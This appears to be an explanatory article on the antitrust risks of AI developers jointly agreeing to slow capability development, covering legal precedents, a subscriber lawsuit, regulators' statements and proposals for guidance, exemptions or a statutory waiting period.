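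A mutual promise to develop AI more slowly could look like an agreement to produce less. The law firm thinks the promise's wording and structure would matter a great deal. Companies that agreed to "collectively slow capability development" would run a much greater risk than companies that paid for joint safety research and each chose their own timetable. Clubic reports that John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks developers have made their position worse by emphasising the slowdown when they could have emphasised common safety procedures that would delay releases.

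An agreement between competitors may be illegal even if its motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. An AI developer that defended an agreement to slow down by arguing that competition leads to unsafe models would be making a similar argument.

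David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic that an agreement to slow AI development could be lawful. He argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He also thinks a slowdown could qualify as an *ancillary restraint*, a limit that helps a legitimate collaboration work. No court appears to have ruled on such an agreement between AI developers.

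AI companies that agree on a common safety standard could be fined if they also agree not to exceed it. According to Clubic, European carmakers worked together on cleaning exhaust gases and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

Sharing information about dangers carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that companies could normally share technical details of cyber threats, such as the signs of an attack and ways to stop it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says this is a useful model for AI developers that want to warn each other about flaws, misuse or incidents. But the statement doesn't settle whether developers may coordinate the speed of development or the timing of releases.

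Any company may slow down alone, so antitrust law does not threaten a unilateral pledge. Mutual conditional pledges carry more antitrust risk, because "we will slow down if you do" resembles an offer. The FTC has treated public offers of this kind as unlawful even when nobody accepted. In 2006 it took action against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, whose chief executive had described on an investor call how his company and its rival could end a price war.

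Subscribers to AI services have already sued, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made an illegal agreement in September 2026 when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's first essay on the same day (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down by itself or ask Congress for rules. The public endorsements seem to be weak evidence of an agreement because they committed nobody to a particular speed, but a signed mutual pledge would give plaintiffs a stronger case.

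### Guidance, exemptions and government standards

In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said his staff discussed the risk of unlawful collaboration between AI companies "every single day" (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). In September FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust exemption and compared them to digging a moat against competitors.

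Two days later Stanley Woodward, by then in charge of the antitrust division, said the government was considering whether to update its 2014 guidance to cover AI. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern but said none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Amodei had published his essay only five days earlier, so the lack of requests doesn't show that the companies were using antitrust law as an excuse.

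New guidance would be the quickest remedy. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. But guidance binds only the agencies, so customers could still sue.

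A statutory exemption would give companies more protection, depending on what it covered. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an effort to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Their proposal would help companies warn each other about a dangerous model, but as described it would not let them agree to stop training one. An existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, partially protects joint research and standards work, but it was not designed for agreements to slow down either.

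Amodei and OpenAI disagree about whether they need an exemption. Amodei asked the government to mediate or to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could already work together without one. Both may be right if Lehane meant joint safety work and Amodei was also thinking of limits on speed.

A government standard would avoid most of the antitrust problem. If Congress imposed a 60-day wait, companies would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with each other. They could even campaign for the rule together, because antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. Until Congress acted, the safest legal option for each company would be to slow down alone, though that would also lose it the most money.
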